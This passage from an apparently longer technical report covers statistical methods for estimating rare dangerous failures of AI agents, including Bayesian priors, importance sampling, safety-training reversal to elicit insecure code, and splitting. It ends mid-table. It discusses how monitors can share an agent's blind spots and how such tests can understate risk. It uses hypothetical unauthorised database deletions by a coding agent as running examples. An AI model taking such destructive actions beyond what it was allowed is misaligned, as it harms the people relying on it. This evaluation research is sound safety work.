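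Bishop and colleagues worked out the limits of this reasoning. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 2,000, or 0.05%. At worst, the remaining 1% is the probability that the system always fails, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as 1.05%. A clean record soon rules out such extreme cases, and the worst-case chance falls to 0.057% after 50 clean demands and 0.0504% after 1,000. It never falls below 0.05%, because the expert has given no grounds for believing in a lower rate.

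Zhao and colleagues use the method to find how long a test must be. Let θ be the prior probability that the failure rate is at most ε, where ε is lower than the limit *p*<sub>0</sub>. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and everything else just above the limit. After *n* clean episodes, the probability that the agent meets the limit is then

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}$$

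For this to reach 95%, the test needs

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p_0-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(19\,\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

For the driving problem, this means that an assessor who is 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million miles, well over the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated without a prior.

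For the coding agent, suppose θ is 90%, ε is one in ten million and the limit is one in a million. The test then needs 830,000 clean episodes. An agent with a rate of one in ten million has a 92% chance of producing that record, and an agent just above the limit has a 44% chance. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 90% and 10% gives 82.8% and 4.4%, and the first is 95% of the total. The table shows how the result changes with the prior.

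| Prior probability that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million | Clean episodes needed for 95% | Probability of meeting the limit after 3 million clean episodes, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.71 million | 62% |
| 50% | 3.27 million | 94% |
| 75% | 2.05 million | 98% |
| 90% | 830,000 | 99% |

The prior requires fewer episodes than the rule of three only if θ is above about 56% and ε is well below the limit. If the expert is 90% sure only that the agent meets the limit, then ε equals *p*<sub>0</sub> and no number of clean episodes is enough, because the worst prior splits its weight between two almost identical rates.

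The conclusion from the short test is only as reliable as the 90% figure it starts from. An agent just above the limit has a 44% chance of passing the short test, compared with 5% for the three-million-episode test, so a developer who tends to be overconfident will release many more agents that exceed the limit if they use the short test. The calculation also assumes that episodes are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which small departures from independence had a large effect.

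They also stress that the worst prior depends on the claim being made. Their own formula is for the chance that the next *m* demands are free of failures. With the same 90% belief and three million clean episodes, it gives the coding agent at least an 89% chance of getting through its next million episodes without a deletion, compared with 75% under the uniform prior.

### How far a clean record can shift the odds

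Kaur avoids specifying a prior at first and asks how much any observer's opinion should change. The calculation compares two possible failure rates, *p* and a lower one, *rp*. After a clean record, the odds that the agent has the higher rate change by the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-np(1-r)}$$

If Λ is 0.5, for example, a clean record halves the odds of the higher rate. To make Λ as small as some threshold τ, the test needs

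$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{p\,(1-r)}$$

Zhao and colleagues' formula is the same calculation, with *r* = ε/*p*<sub>0</sub> and a τ that depends on the prior. Kaur's τ also depends on how bad each wrong decision would be. Suppose an agent's rate of catastrophic actions is equally likely to be one in a million or half that, and releasing a dangerous agent is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The clean record then has to shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 100, which takes 9.2 million episodes.

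Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in the odds that one result can produce within a given budget. With *r* = 0.5, which Kaur considers the most common improvement in safety reports, and a budget of 100,000 trials, if *p* is below about 1.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> (one in 72,000), a clean record cannot shift the odds by a factor of two. Kaur concludes that claims about rarer harms must rest on other evidence, and that asking for larger benchmarks is a mistake.

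This floor depends on the budget, and 100,000 trials is a low number for an agent with cheap episodes. At the $2.11 per episode calculated earlier, that test would cost $211,000. Three million episodes would cost $6.3 million and lower the floor to one in 2.2 million. However, a factor of two is a weak standard. Starting from even odds, it leaves a 33% chance that the agent has the higher rate. Requiring a factor of 20 reduces that chance to about 5% but raises the floor for 100,000 trials to one in 17,000.

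A developer also needs a longer test to distinguish failure rates that are only a factor of two apart, but the increase is limited. Shifting the odds between one in a million and one in two million by a factor of 20 takes six million clean episodes. If the alternative to one in a million is an agent that practically never fails, three million are enough, as in the rule of three.

The choice of *r* matters far more when the test produces a failure. A single failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by roughly 1/*r*, so with *r* = 0.5 it can at most double the odds of the higher rate. Kaur calculates that one failure carries more evidence than a clean record when *p* is below

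$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

which is 0.13% for a test of 520 prompts and about seven in a million for 100,000. At a rate of 1% and 520 prompts, the clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, measured in bits. This sounds as if a clean record could cancel out a failure, but here both results favour the *lower* rate. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three times, so a single failure is fewer than either would lead one to expect. Kaur notes this reversal but does not give it much prominence.

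The next table does the same comparison for three million episodes of the coding agent. The higher rate is always one in a million.

| Lower rate | With no deletions, the odds shift toward | With one deletion, the odds shift toward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 million | the lower rate, by a factor of 4.5 | the lower rate, by a factor of 2.2 |
| 1 in 10 million | the lower rate, by 15 | the lower rate, by 1.5 |
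| 1 in 100 million | the lower rate, by 19 | the higher rate, by 5.1 |
| 1 in a billion | the lower rate, by 20 | the higher rate, by 50 |

So one deletion mildly supports a developer's claim to have halved the failure rate, but is strong evidence against a claim to have made the agent a thousand times safer. The evidence from a clean record is nearly the same in the last three rows.

### The audit of eight test suites

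Kaur applies this arithmetic to eight published sets of safety prompts, which contain between 250 and 2,100 items. If the true harm rate is 1%, seven of the eight are large enough that a model would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. If the rate is 0.1%, a model would have a 59% chance of getting through the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, without a failure.

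Detecting an improvement is harder. If a new model halved a harm rate of 1%, the sets' chances of detecting the change would range from 15% to 59%. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur assumes the harm rates, so the audit measures the size of the sets and not the behaviour of any model. It also mixes different kinds of test, since XSTest mostly checks whether models refuse harmless requests and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Even allowing for both limitations, the sets are too small to provide much evidence about rare actions. A model that fails once in a million prompts would complete even the largest set without a failure 99.8% of the time, so a clean result would barely change anyone's opinion.

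### What could justify a strong prior

The obvious source of earlier evidence is the record of previous versions. Littlewood and Strigini treat each product of a development process as a trial of that process. If nothing else is known and all *n* earlier products met the requirement, the probability that the next one will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Suppose ten earlier versions of the coding agent each completed 30 million customer episodes without a deletion, which bounds each one's rate at about one in ten million. The formula gives the eleventh version a 92% chance of being equally safe. With that prior, it needs about 610,000 clean test episodes. But at a million episodes a day, collecting the earlier records took 300 days, and somebody had to check them carefully enough to notice a deletion.

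Ten versions built on two underlying models may also provide little more evidence than two versions would. If they count as only two, the prior probability drops to 75%, and the test needs 2.05 million episodes. Shared training makes an old model's record more relevant to its successor, but it also means the old models may all have the same undiscovered fault. Littlewood and Strigini add that a new product can differ from its predecessors in an important way that nobody has seen before, and that there is no accepted measure of similarity between software products.

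Some conservative methods carry evidence across an update. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one that uses safe operation before a change as evidence of safety afterwards, assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption is usually in doubt for a retrained language model.

Published safety reports seldom give enough detail to set a prior. Kaur reviewed nine and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. Even that result, from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, is hard to use. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts led to a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

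A developer might instead base the prior on a second model that monitors the agent. If the agent attempts an unauthorised deletion once in 1,000 episodes and the monitor misses one attempt in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a million, provided the failures are independent. If the monitor misses exactly the attempts this agent makes, the combined rate stays at one in 1,000. Models trained on similar data are likely to have related weaknesses, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. The incident replications also suggest this, since the choice of model made little difference in them.

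Controls outside the model provide a better basis for confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a self-driving car could come from simple safety systems that use no machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. For the coding agent, the equivalent is a database account without permission to delete production rows. Engineers can inspect the account's permissions and run a script that tries to delete rows with the agent's credentials.

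Such a control may even justify some belief that the failure rate is exactly zero, which would be hard to defend for a language model that chooses its words partly at random. Bishop and colleagues show that if their expert is also 50% sure the system has no faults, the worst-case chance of failure after 1,000 clean demands is 0.019% instead of 0.050%, and it keeps falling as the record grows. The prior still has to allow for mistakes in setting up the control, like the misconfiguration behind the break-ins in Anthropic's tests.

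## Importance sampling: testing where failures are common and reweighting

A tester who measures a one-in-a-million failure rate directly uses almost the whole testing budget on episodes without a failure. Importance sampling avoids most of these episodes. The tester makes failures common by altering the agent or the mix of tasks, then counts each failure as a small fraction of one to correct for the change. In *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, Hesterberg (1995) traces the method's use for small probabilities back to nuclear shielding calculations in 1950.

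### The estimator

Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that an ordinary test episode goes exactly like *y*, including the task and everything the agent does. The failure probability *p* is the sum of *P*(*y*) over all failing episodes. The tester samples instead from an altered distribution *Q*, the proposal, which gives the same episodes different probabilities. Multiplying and dividing by *Q* leaves the sum unchanged:

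$$p=\sum_y P(y)\,C(y)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,C(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over episodes drawn from *Q*, so the tester can run *N* of them and compute

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i)\,C(y_i),\qquad w(y)=\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

where *w* is the importance weight. If the altered agent carries out a particular deletion 100,000 times as often as the real one, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeats of the test is exactly *p*, as long as *Q* gives some probability to every failure that is possible under *P*.

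How far a single estimate strays from *p* depends on how often the proposal fails and on how much the weights vary. If a share *r* of the proposal's episodes are failures, their weights average *p*/*r*. Yang and colleagues split the variance accordingly:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here χ² is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean. It is zero if all the weights are equal.

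The ideal proposal makes both terms zero. It produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original agent produces them, so every weight equals *p* and a single episode gives *p* exactly. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because computing its probabilities requires knowing *p*, so practitioners look for one close to it.

Suppose the coding agent deletes a database once in a million episodes, and a proposal raises that to 10% of episodes. If all deletions have equal weight, each has a weight of one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 episodes produces about 100 deletions, and the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Its standard error is $\sqrt{9/1{,}000}$ of the true rate, or about 9.5%. Direct sampling needs about 111 million episodes for the same precision. At the earlier price of $2.11 per episode, direct sampling would cost about $234 million, while importance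 sampling would cost $2,110 plus the cost of finding the proposal.

Uneven weights use up some of this gain. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

taken here over the failures in the sample. A hundred failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one of them has 100 times the weight of each of the others, it falls to 3.9, and that one episode supplies half of the estimate. In a large sample it is close to the number of failures divided by 1 + χ², a connection that *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews.

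### When the proposal misses a way of failing

Now suppose the agent deletes the database either by issuing a deletion command or by running a test suite whose setup step recreates a table, each with a probability of one in two million. Under the proposal, the agent issues the command in 10% of episodes but runs the destructive setup step only once in a billion episodes.

A test of 1,000 proposal episodes again produces about 100 deletions, all by command. Each has a weight of 0.0000005/0.1, or one in 200,000, so the estimate is 0.5 in a million, half the true rate. The standard error is still 9.5%, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.6 in a million, and the effective sample size is 100 out of 100, so there is no sign in the data that the estimate is wrong.

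The estimator is still unbiased. In one test out of a million, the setup step occurs, with a weight of 500, and the estimate is about 50%. Averaged over all million tests, that high estimate makes up the missing half. A developer who runs one test will almost certainly get the estimate that is too low.

Yang and colleagues therefore warn that the weights in a sample can't be used to certify that the sampling covers failures missing from that sample. Similarly, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, say the variance of the sampled weights is an unreliable sign that an estimate has converged.

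Grading errors, by contrast, push the estimate up. Harmless episodes are slightly rarer under this proposal than under the original agent, so their weights average 1.1. If the grader mistakes one harmless episode for a deletion, the estimate rises from one in a million to more than one in 1,000. People therefore have to review every flagged episode here too, though there are only about 100.

### Changing the mix of tasks

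One way to build a proposal is to keep the agent unchanged and choose tasks on which it tends to fail. Kim and colleagues did this with nine school maths problems, turning each into a template with about 100,000 variants that differed in names and numbers. They found that failures clustered. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

Kim and colleagues found the proposal with the cross-entropy method, which searches a family of distributions for the one closest to the ideal proposal. The method first samples all variants equally. After each round, it keeps the failures, weights them by *P*/*Q*, and computes the share of the weighted failures that had each value of each parameter. It then moves the sampling probabilities part of the way toward those shares. They ran ten rounds, then mixed 10% to 50% of the original distribution back in.

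The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template where it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Most of the other savings were between 1-fold and 17-fold. The 156-fold figure depends on majority voting, since Kim and colleagues counted a failure only if the most common of 16 answers was wrong. Voting removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors. With 4 answers instead of 16, the same setting saved almost nothing (1.06-fold). An agent's action, such as deleting a database, takes effect without a majority vote, so the 1.06-fold figure may be the better guide for agents.

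A simple calculation shows why the savings are usually modest. If a share π of tasks accounts for a share *f* of rare failures, then changing how often those tasks come up can reduce the number of episodes by at most a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\left(\sqrt{\pi f}+\sqrt{(1-\pi)(1-f)}\right)^2}$$

If 2% of tasks cause 82% of deletions, importance sampling can reduce the number of tests by at most a factor of 3.3, because the tester still has to measure the other 18% of deletions. If those tasks cause 99% of deletions, the maximum reduction is a factor of 17.

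The search also has to find failures before it can adjust its sampling probabilities. The largest search that Kim and colleagues ran had ten rounds of 100,000 episodes. At a failure rate of one in a million, a search of that size would have a 37% chance of finding no failures. The rates they measured were far higher, from about 0.03% to a few percent. They also reported only settings whose 99% intervals contained the reference value in 98% to 100% of repeats, which nobody can check when the true rate is unknown.

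A large practical advantage of this approach is that the tester chose the distribution of tasks and so knows *P* and *Q* exactly, without access to the model's internals.

### Changing the model

The other way to build a proposal is to alter the model and keep the task fixed. This measures *q*(*x*), the failure probability on that one task, rather than the average over tasks.

Angell and colleagues made less safe versions of five chat models by shifting their internal activations. A stronger shift produced harmful answers more often, but it also made the answers less like the original model's, which made the weights more uneven. To limit this, they blended the shifted model with the original at each token, or switched back to the original partway through an answer. They chose the settings by the cross-entropy criterion, using a tenth of their 313 harmful requests. At harm rates near one in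 10,000, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples could be enough. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in two of the models, and it reduced the number of samples needed more for flattery, which was rarer.

The reference values came from 10,000 direct samples per request, and the comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful samples. It therefore checks the estimates only down to probabilities of about one in 10,000. Some estimates are far smaller, such as five in a trillion for a request to the model Phi-4. That estimate might be right, or it might be too low because the proposal missed the most likely way for Phi-4 to answer the request.

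Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose probability they could calculate another way. A typical event was a certain word appearing in a text of up to 50 tokens. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, so ordinary samples allow a precise estimate of the word's probability even if the word never appears in them. They tested 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on the small models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2.

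Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event. It trains on a substitute signal, such as the probability of the target word at each step, which is useful even when the event doesn't happen, so training can start without any examples of the event. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original and is strengthened whenever the effective sample size gets too low. When the penalty was fixed and weak, the copy produced the event in only a few ways and the estimates were far too low, while a strong fixed penalty left the event too rare to sample.

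Yang and colleagues asked how many samples each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. Direct sampling needs about 3/*p*, as in the rule of three. For GPT-2 with texts of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, direct sampling needed 92 million samples on average, while the trained proposal needed about 1,100. With training included, the reduction was about 950-fold, and it stayed above 800-fold for shorter texts and stricter accuracy requirements.

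The savings were smaller for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in a given order, the best saving was 35-fold including training. When they could appear in any order, it was 11-fold, because the proposal had to cover every order. For events more common than about one in 30,000, training took more effort than it saved.

A factor of ten is a loose standard compared with the 10% error in the worked example, but Yang and colleagues had a good reason to measure error in orders of magnitude. The usual measure, mean squared error relative to *p*, can favor an estimator that misses the event. When *p* is one in 10 billion, direct sampling with 1,000 samples has a relative squared error of about 10 million, while always answering "zero", which is useless, gives an error of exactly 1. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the event with the worst estimates showed the largest improvement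 on this measure.

For the coding agent, it would be hard to find a suitable substitute for the event. Yang and colleagues suggest using something the failure requires, such as the agent issuing a delete command. It doesn't matter much if the substitute also covers harmless episodes, since the grader will identify those. But if it leaves out some failures, training may make them even rarer. A substitute based on delete commands would miss the case of the test suite that recreates a table.

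Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use splitting instead of learning a proposal distribution. Splitting concentrates effort on partial outputs that look likely to end in failure.

### Undoing safety training

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, derived their proposal distribution from safety training. They trained the model Qwen3-8B to write secure code, for example to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. They then reversed the change that training had made to the token probabilities, and kept going past the original model until insecure code was common.

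To decide how far to go, they measured how much the output distribution had moved at each setting, which requires no grading. They graded only one batch of 1,024 samples, at the chosen setting, and made two estimates from it. One is the importance-sampling estimate. The other extrapolates, using the fact that if α is the strength of the amplification and *P*(α) the resulting failure rate, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y)\;\Big|\;y\text{ is a failure}\right]$$

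The right-hand side is an average over the sampled failures, with each term computed from the token probabilities. This average gives the slope of the log failure rate at the chosen setting, and ALE uses that slope to extrapolate linearly back to the trained model. Logit path extrapolation, a related method, instead fits the line to several graded batches. Of 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000.

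Importance sampling was slightly more accurate than extrapolation on short expressions, where each failure takes a single form. With a proposal chosen by the cross-entropy criterion, its median error was a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, but it needed about four times as many graded samples. On whole functions, which can fail in several ways, its accuracy depended on coverage. Coverage is the share of the trained model's failures, found by direct sampling, whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures. The table shows seven of the 12 cases. An estimate of 1 would be exactly right.

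| Coverage | Failure rate by direct count | Importance sampling, relative to the count | Its 95% interval | Extrapolation, relative to the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 8,300 | 0.013 | 0.008 to 0.02 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 0.19 to 52 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 1 in 12,500 | 0.041 | 0.021 to 0.091 | 0.12 |
| 61% | 1 in 900 | 4.56 | 0.79 to 13 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 1 in 260 | 1.32 | 0.85 to 2.11 | 5.03 |
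| 97% | 1 in 5,300 | 1.08 | 0.58 to 1.91 | 1.88 |
| 100% | 1 in 140 | 0.94 | 0.66 to 1.36 | 1.21 |

The first row shows the two-routes example in real data. The estimate is 77 times too low, and its narrow interval is far from the true value. In the second row, a failure that the proposal rarely produces appeared once and accounted for most of the estimate. The tester can't use coverage as a warning, because measuring it requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

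The second and third rows also suggest why coverage was low. In both, the model had learned to use a safe parser. All the failing code in the direct count used that parser, and it failed the security test only because it didn't handle one kind of error. Undoing the training would mainly bring back the unsafe parser, which is a different failure. The same could easily happen with the coding agent, because a proposal that reverses safety training will tend to produce the failures that training removed rather than the ones the released agent still has.

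More amplification can also make estimates worse without any visible sign. When Reichherzer and colleagues pushed 35 targets three steps beyond the chosen setting, the median error was still only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single sequence of code had supplied 99.1% of that target's estimate at two steps, and it didn't appear in the batch at three.

### Long episodes

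All these outputs are much shorter than the 25,000 tokens that the coding agent in the earlier cost example writes over 50 calls. Yang and colleagues stopped at 50 tokens, and the functions above had limits of around 160.

The probability of an episode is a product with one factor for every token the model writes and one for every response from its environment. The environment responds to a given command in the same way whichever model sent it, so its factors cancel in the weight:

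$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(y_t\mid\text{history})}{Q(y_t\mid\text{history})}$$

This means the tester doesn't need a probability model of the database or the file system. Angell and colleagues give a similar formula for conversations with a simulated user, but they tested only single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first.

However, small differences multiply across tokens. Suppose the ratio at each token typically differs from 1 by a few percent, independently of the others, and the proposal fails in 10% of episodes. A 4% difference per token increases the number of samples needed by only 9% over 50 tokens, but by far more over 25,000.

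| Typical difference per token | Samples before the estimate is roughly right | Samples for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35 | 12,000 |
| 2% | 1,500 | 22 million |
| 3% | 770,000 | 5.9 trillion |
| 4% | 4.9 billion | 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

Direct sampling needs 100 million episodes to estimate a one-in-a-million failure rate with a 10% relative standard error, so by that measure the proposal distribution already offers no advantage over direct sampling at 3%.

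The last column comes from the variance formula, which overstates the problem, because a few enormous weights that hardly ever occur dominate the variance. The middle column uses a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis. They show that the number of samples both necessary and sufficient for a roughly correct estimate is about

$$N\approx e^{D(P_F\,\|\,Q)}$$

Here *P<sub>F</sub>* is the original distribution restricted to failing episodes, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*P<sub>F</sub>*/*Q*) over those episodes. The threshold is approximate, with a margin on either side that depends on how much the log weights vary. With samples much smaller than the threshold, the estimated failure rate is usually too low, which makes the agent look safer than it is. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates this threshold for rare events and notes that it can be finite even when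 the variance is infinite.

With a fixed difference per token, *D* grows in proportion to the length of the episode, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially. But importance sampling can still work over long episodes if the proposal closely resembles the failures. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider a fair coin that lands heads at least 90 times in 100 tosses, which has a probability of about 1.5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. (Their paper gives a figure near 10<sup>−45</sup>, which must be a slip, since even 100 heads in 100 tosses has a probability of about 10<sup>−30</sup>.) Sampling from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives a 10% standard error with about 510 runs of 100 tosses. The probabilities for each toss have changed by far more than 4%, but nearly all of the estimate comes from runs with 90 or 91 heads, which have similar weights.

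An agent's failures are less uniform. A more promising approach is to alter the model for only a small part of the episode, as Angell and colleagues did when they switched back to the original model partway through an answer. Every unaltered token contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the episode's weight. If the tester alters only 500 of the 25,000 tokens, by 4% each, and the proposal still fails 10% of the time, about 2,100 episodes are enough for a 10% standard error. But the tester has to know the step at which the agent decides to delete the database. Deletions that begin at other steps stay as rare as before, so the estimate will probably leave them out.

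Calculating the importance weight also requires the probability of every token under both models, including any reasoning hidden from users. These probabilities must reflect sampling settings such as temperature. A developer can get them from its own model, but an outside tester who reaches the agent through a commercial interface often can't. Angell and colleagues need the model's parameters to build their proposals, and Reichherzer and colleagues need token probabilities from the model before and after training.

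### A clean record under the proposal

Suppose the developer runs 1,000 episodes of the altered agent and sees no failures. If the alteration makes deletions 100,000 times as common, this looks like very strong evidence that the original agent is safe.

The rule of three limits the *altered* agent's failure rate to 3/*N*. The original agent's rate is that rate times the average weight of the failures, so

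$$p\le\frac{3}{N}\,w_{\max}$$

where *w*<sub>max</sub> is the largest weight that any failing episode could have. With a cap of one in 100,000, a clean record of 1,000 episodes would limit *p* to three in 100 million. But a clean record contains no failures, so it gives no information about their weights. To justify the cap, the developer would have to show that the alteration makes every possible way of deleting the database at least 100,000 times likelier, including the ways that nobody has thought of.

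Hesterberg's defensive mixture provides a cap without any such argument. In a randomly chosen share λ of the episodes, the tester runs the original agent. Every episode then has at least λ times its original probability, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. This protects an estimate from the worst effects of a bad proposal, and Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. But for a clean record it gives only

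$$p\le\frac{3}{\lambda N}$$

If 10% of the episodes come from the original agent (λ = 0.1), a bound of one in a million takes 30 million episodes, ten times as many as direct sampling. This is because the bound is the same as the λ*N* episodes from the original agent would support alone.

The two models have to be mixed by whole episodes, with one model chosen to generate each episode. Angell and colleagues instead blend the models at each token. This keeps every weight finite, but the cap of 1/λ applies per token and multiplies over the episode. With an even blend over 25,000 tokens, the cap is 2<sup>25,000</sup>.

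A test that finds some failures can still miss others. Suppose half of 1,000 episodes come from the original agent and half from a proposal that often issues deletion commands. The test may measure the rate of those commands precisely, at one in two million. If the agent also deletes the database through a setup step once in 1,000 episodes, and the proposal never does, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 episodes from the original agent will show this failure. Without an argument that the proposal covers all the ways the agent can fail, the upper bound on the total failure rate is still about 0.6%.

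A lower bound is much easier to get. Weights are never negative, so by Markov's inequality an unbiased estimate is more than 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of tests. If 1,000 proposal episodes give an estimate of one in 10,000, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least one in 200,000, even if the proposal missed some failures. That is five times the one-in-a-million limit, so the developer can reject the agent without running three million ordinary episodes. The bound requires correct grading and a proposal that the developer fixed before drawing the sample.

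## Splitting: continuing the episodes that come closest to failure

Splitting makes rare failures easier to measure without altering the agent. The tester pauses a batch of episodes partway, picks those that have come closest to failure, and continues each several times. The original agent chooses every action, so the tester doesn't need importance weights, which vary enormously over long episodes. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

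### A small probability as a product

Suppose the coding agent can delete the database only after passing through a series of stages, each closer to the deletion than the last. Let *F*<sub>1</sub> be the event that an episode reaches the first stage, *F*<sub>2</sub> the second, and so on up to *F<sub>K</sub>*, the deletion itself. Then

$$p=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_K\mid F_{K-1})$$

A failure probability of one in a million can be the product of six probabilities of one in ten, and a few hundred runs are enough to estimate each of them fairly well.

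The tester needs a progress score, a number computed from a partial episode that tends to rise as failure approaches. With *N* runs per level, the procedure is:

1. Start *N* episodes and let each run until its score reaches the first threshold or the episode ends.
2. Divide the number that reached the threshold by *N*. This estimates the first probability in the product.
3. Save the complete state of each successful run at the moment it reached the threshold, and drop the other runs.
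4. Start *N* new runs from the saved states, using each state about equally often. If 100 of 1,000 runs got through, each gets ten copies, and each copy carries a tenth of its parent's probability.
5. Repeat with the next threshold. The last threshold is failure itself, and the product of the measured fractions estimates *p*.

According to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), this estimate is unbiased if the runs at each level are independent draws. In that ideal case, its variance relative to *p*² is approximately

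$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of getting through level *k*. With six levels of 0.1 and 1,000 runs at each, every level contributes 0.009. The total is 0.054, and its square root gives a relative error of about 23%. Direct sampling needs about 18.5 million full episodes for the same error, against 6,000 partial ones here. At $2.11 per full episode, the cost falls from $39 million to less than $13,000.

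The number of levels matters, but it doesn't have to be exactly optimal. The table shows how many runs are needed for a 23% error when *p* is one in a million and all levels are equally hard.

| Levels | Chance of getting through each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct sampling) | 1 in a million | 18.5 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 74,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 16,500 |
| 6 | 1 in 10 | 6,000 |
| 20 | about 1 in 2 | 7,400 |

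Some versions make a fixed number of copies of each successful run instead of keeping *N* constant. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) describes a 1999 analysis in which Glasserman and colleagues favoured keeping the expected population stable. If a tenth of runs get through each level, making ten copies of each successful run keeps it stable. Five copies would shrink 1,000 runs to about 31 by the sixth level, and twenty would increase them to 32,000.

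A tester who doesn't know where to put the thresholds can set them from the runs' scores. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes adaptive splitting, which typically keeps a fixed share of the runs, such as the highest-scoring tenth, and uses the lowest score among those kept as the next threshold.

### Copies that share a past

The 23% error assumes that all the states saved at a level are equally dangerous. In practice they differ, so copies of the same state tend to succeed or fail together. With ten copies per state and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance from each level after the first is multiplied by a design effect of 1 + 9ρ. A correlation of 0.1 raises the error from 23% to about 31%, and 0.5 raises it to about 51%. The true error will usually be larger, because this calculation includes only the correlation between copies of the same state, and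 runs copied from different states can also share an earlier ancestor. Even if all the states at each level were equally dangerous, the 100 or so failures at the end would descend from only about 29 of the first 1,000 runs.

All copies of an episode also work on the same task. In the earlier example of an agent that reacts only to a configuration file found in one task in a million, the first 1,000 tasks have a 0.1% chance of including that file, and copying their episodes can't add it. Splitting therefore helps most with failures that depend on what the agent happens to do on a task. If harm depends mostly on the task, as the incident replications suggest, copying episodes will save much less than the ideal calculation implies.

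### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues applied a version of splitting called Weighted Ensemble to language models. Huber and Kim introduced the method in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. At each checkpoint, it sorts the partial runs into groups and gives every group about the same number of continuations.

For example, suppose 100 partial episodes of the coding agent each have a weight of 0.01. At a checkpoint, 98 are still editing code and two have connected to the production database. The method runs 50 continuations from each group. The code-editing episodes have a combined weight of 0.98, so each of their continuations gets 0.0196. The two connected episodes have a combined weight of 0.02, so each of their continuations gets 0.0004. If five continuations of the connected episodes end in a deletion and no others do, the estimated probability of a deletion is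 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, because each group keeps its total weight. It is less noisy when the runs in each group have similar chances of failing. Liu and colleagues found that the failure score is a poor guide early in a text, so they first grouped partial texts by the model's internal representations (the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text) and switched to the failure score at a later checkpoint.

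Their main test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. A failure was a story that a classifier rated as toxic. For one prompt, direct sampling gave a failure probability of 1.24 in 100,000. Each Weighted Ensemble estimate used 14,336 stories. The table shows results over repeated estimates.

| How the method grouped partial stories | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Estimates of zero | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
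|---|---|---|---|
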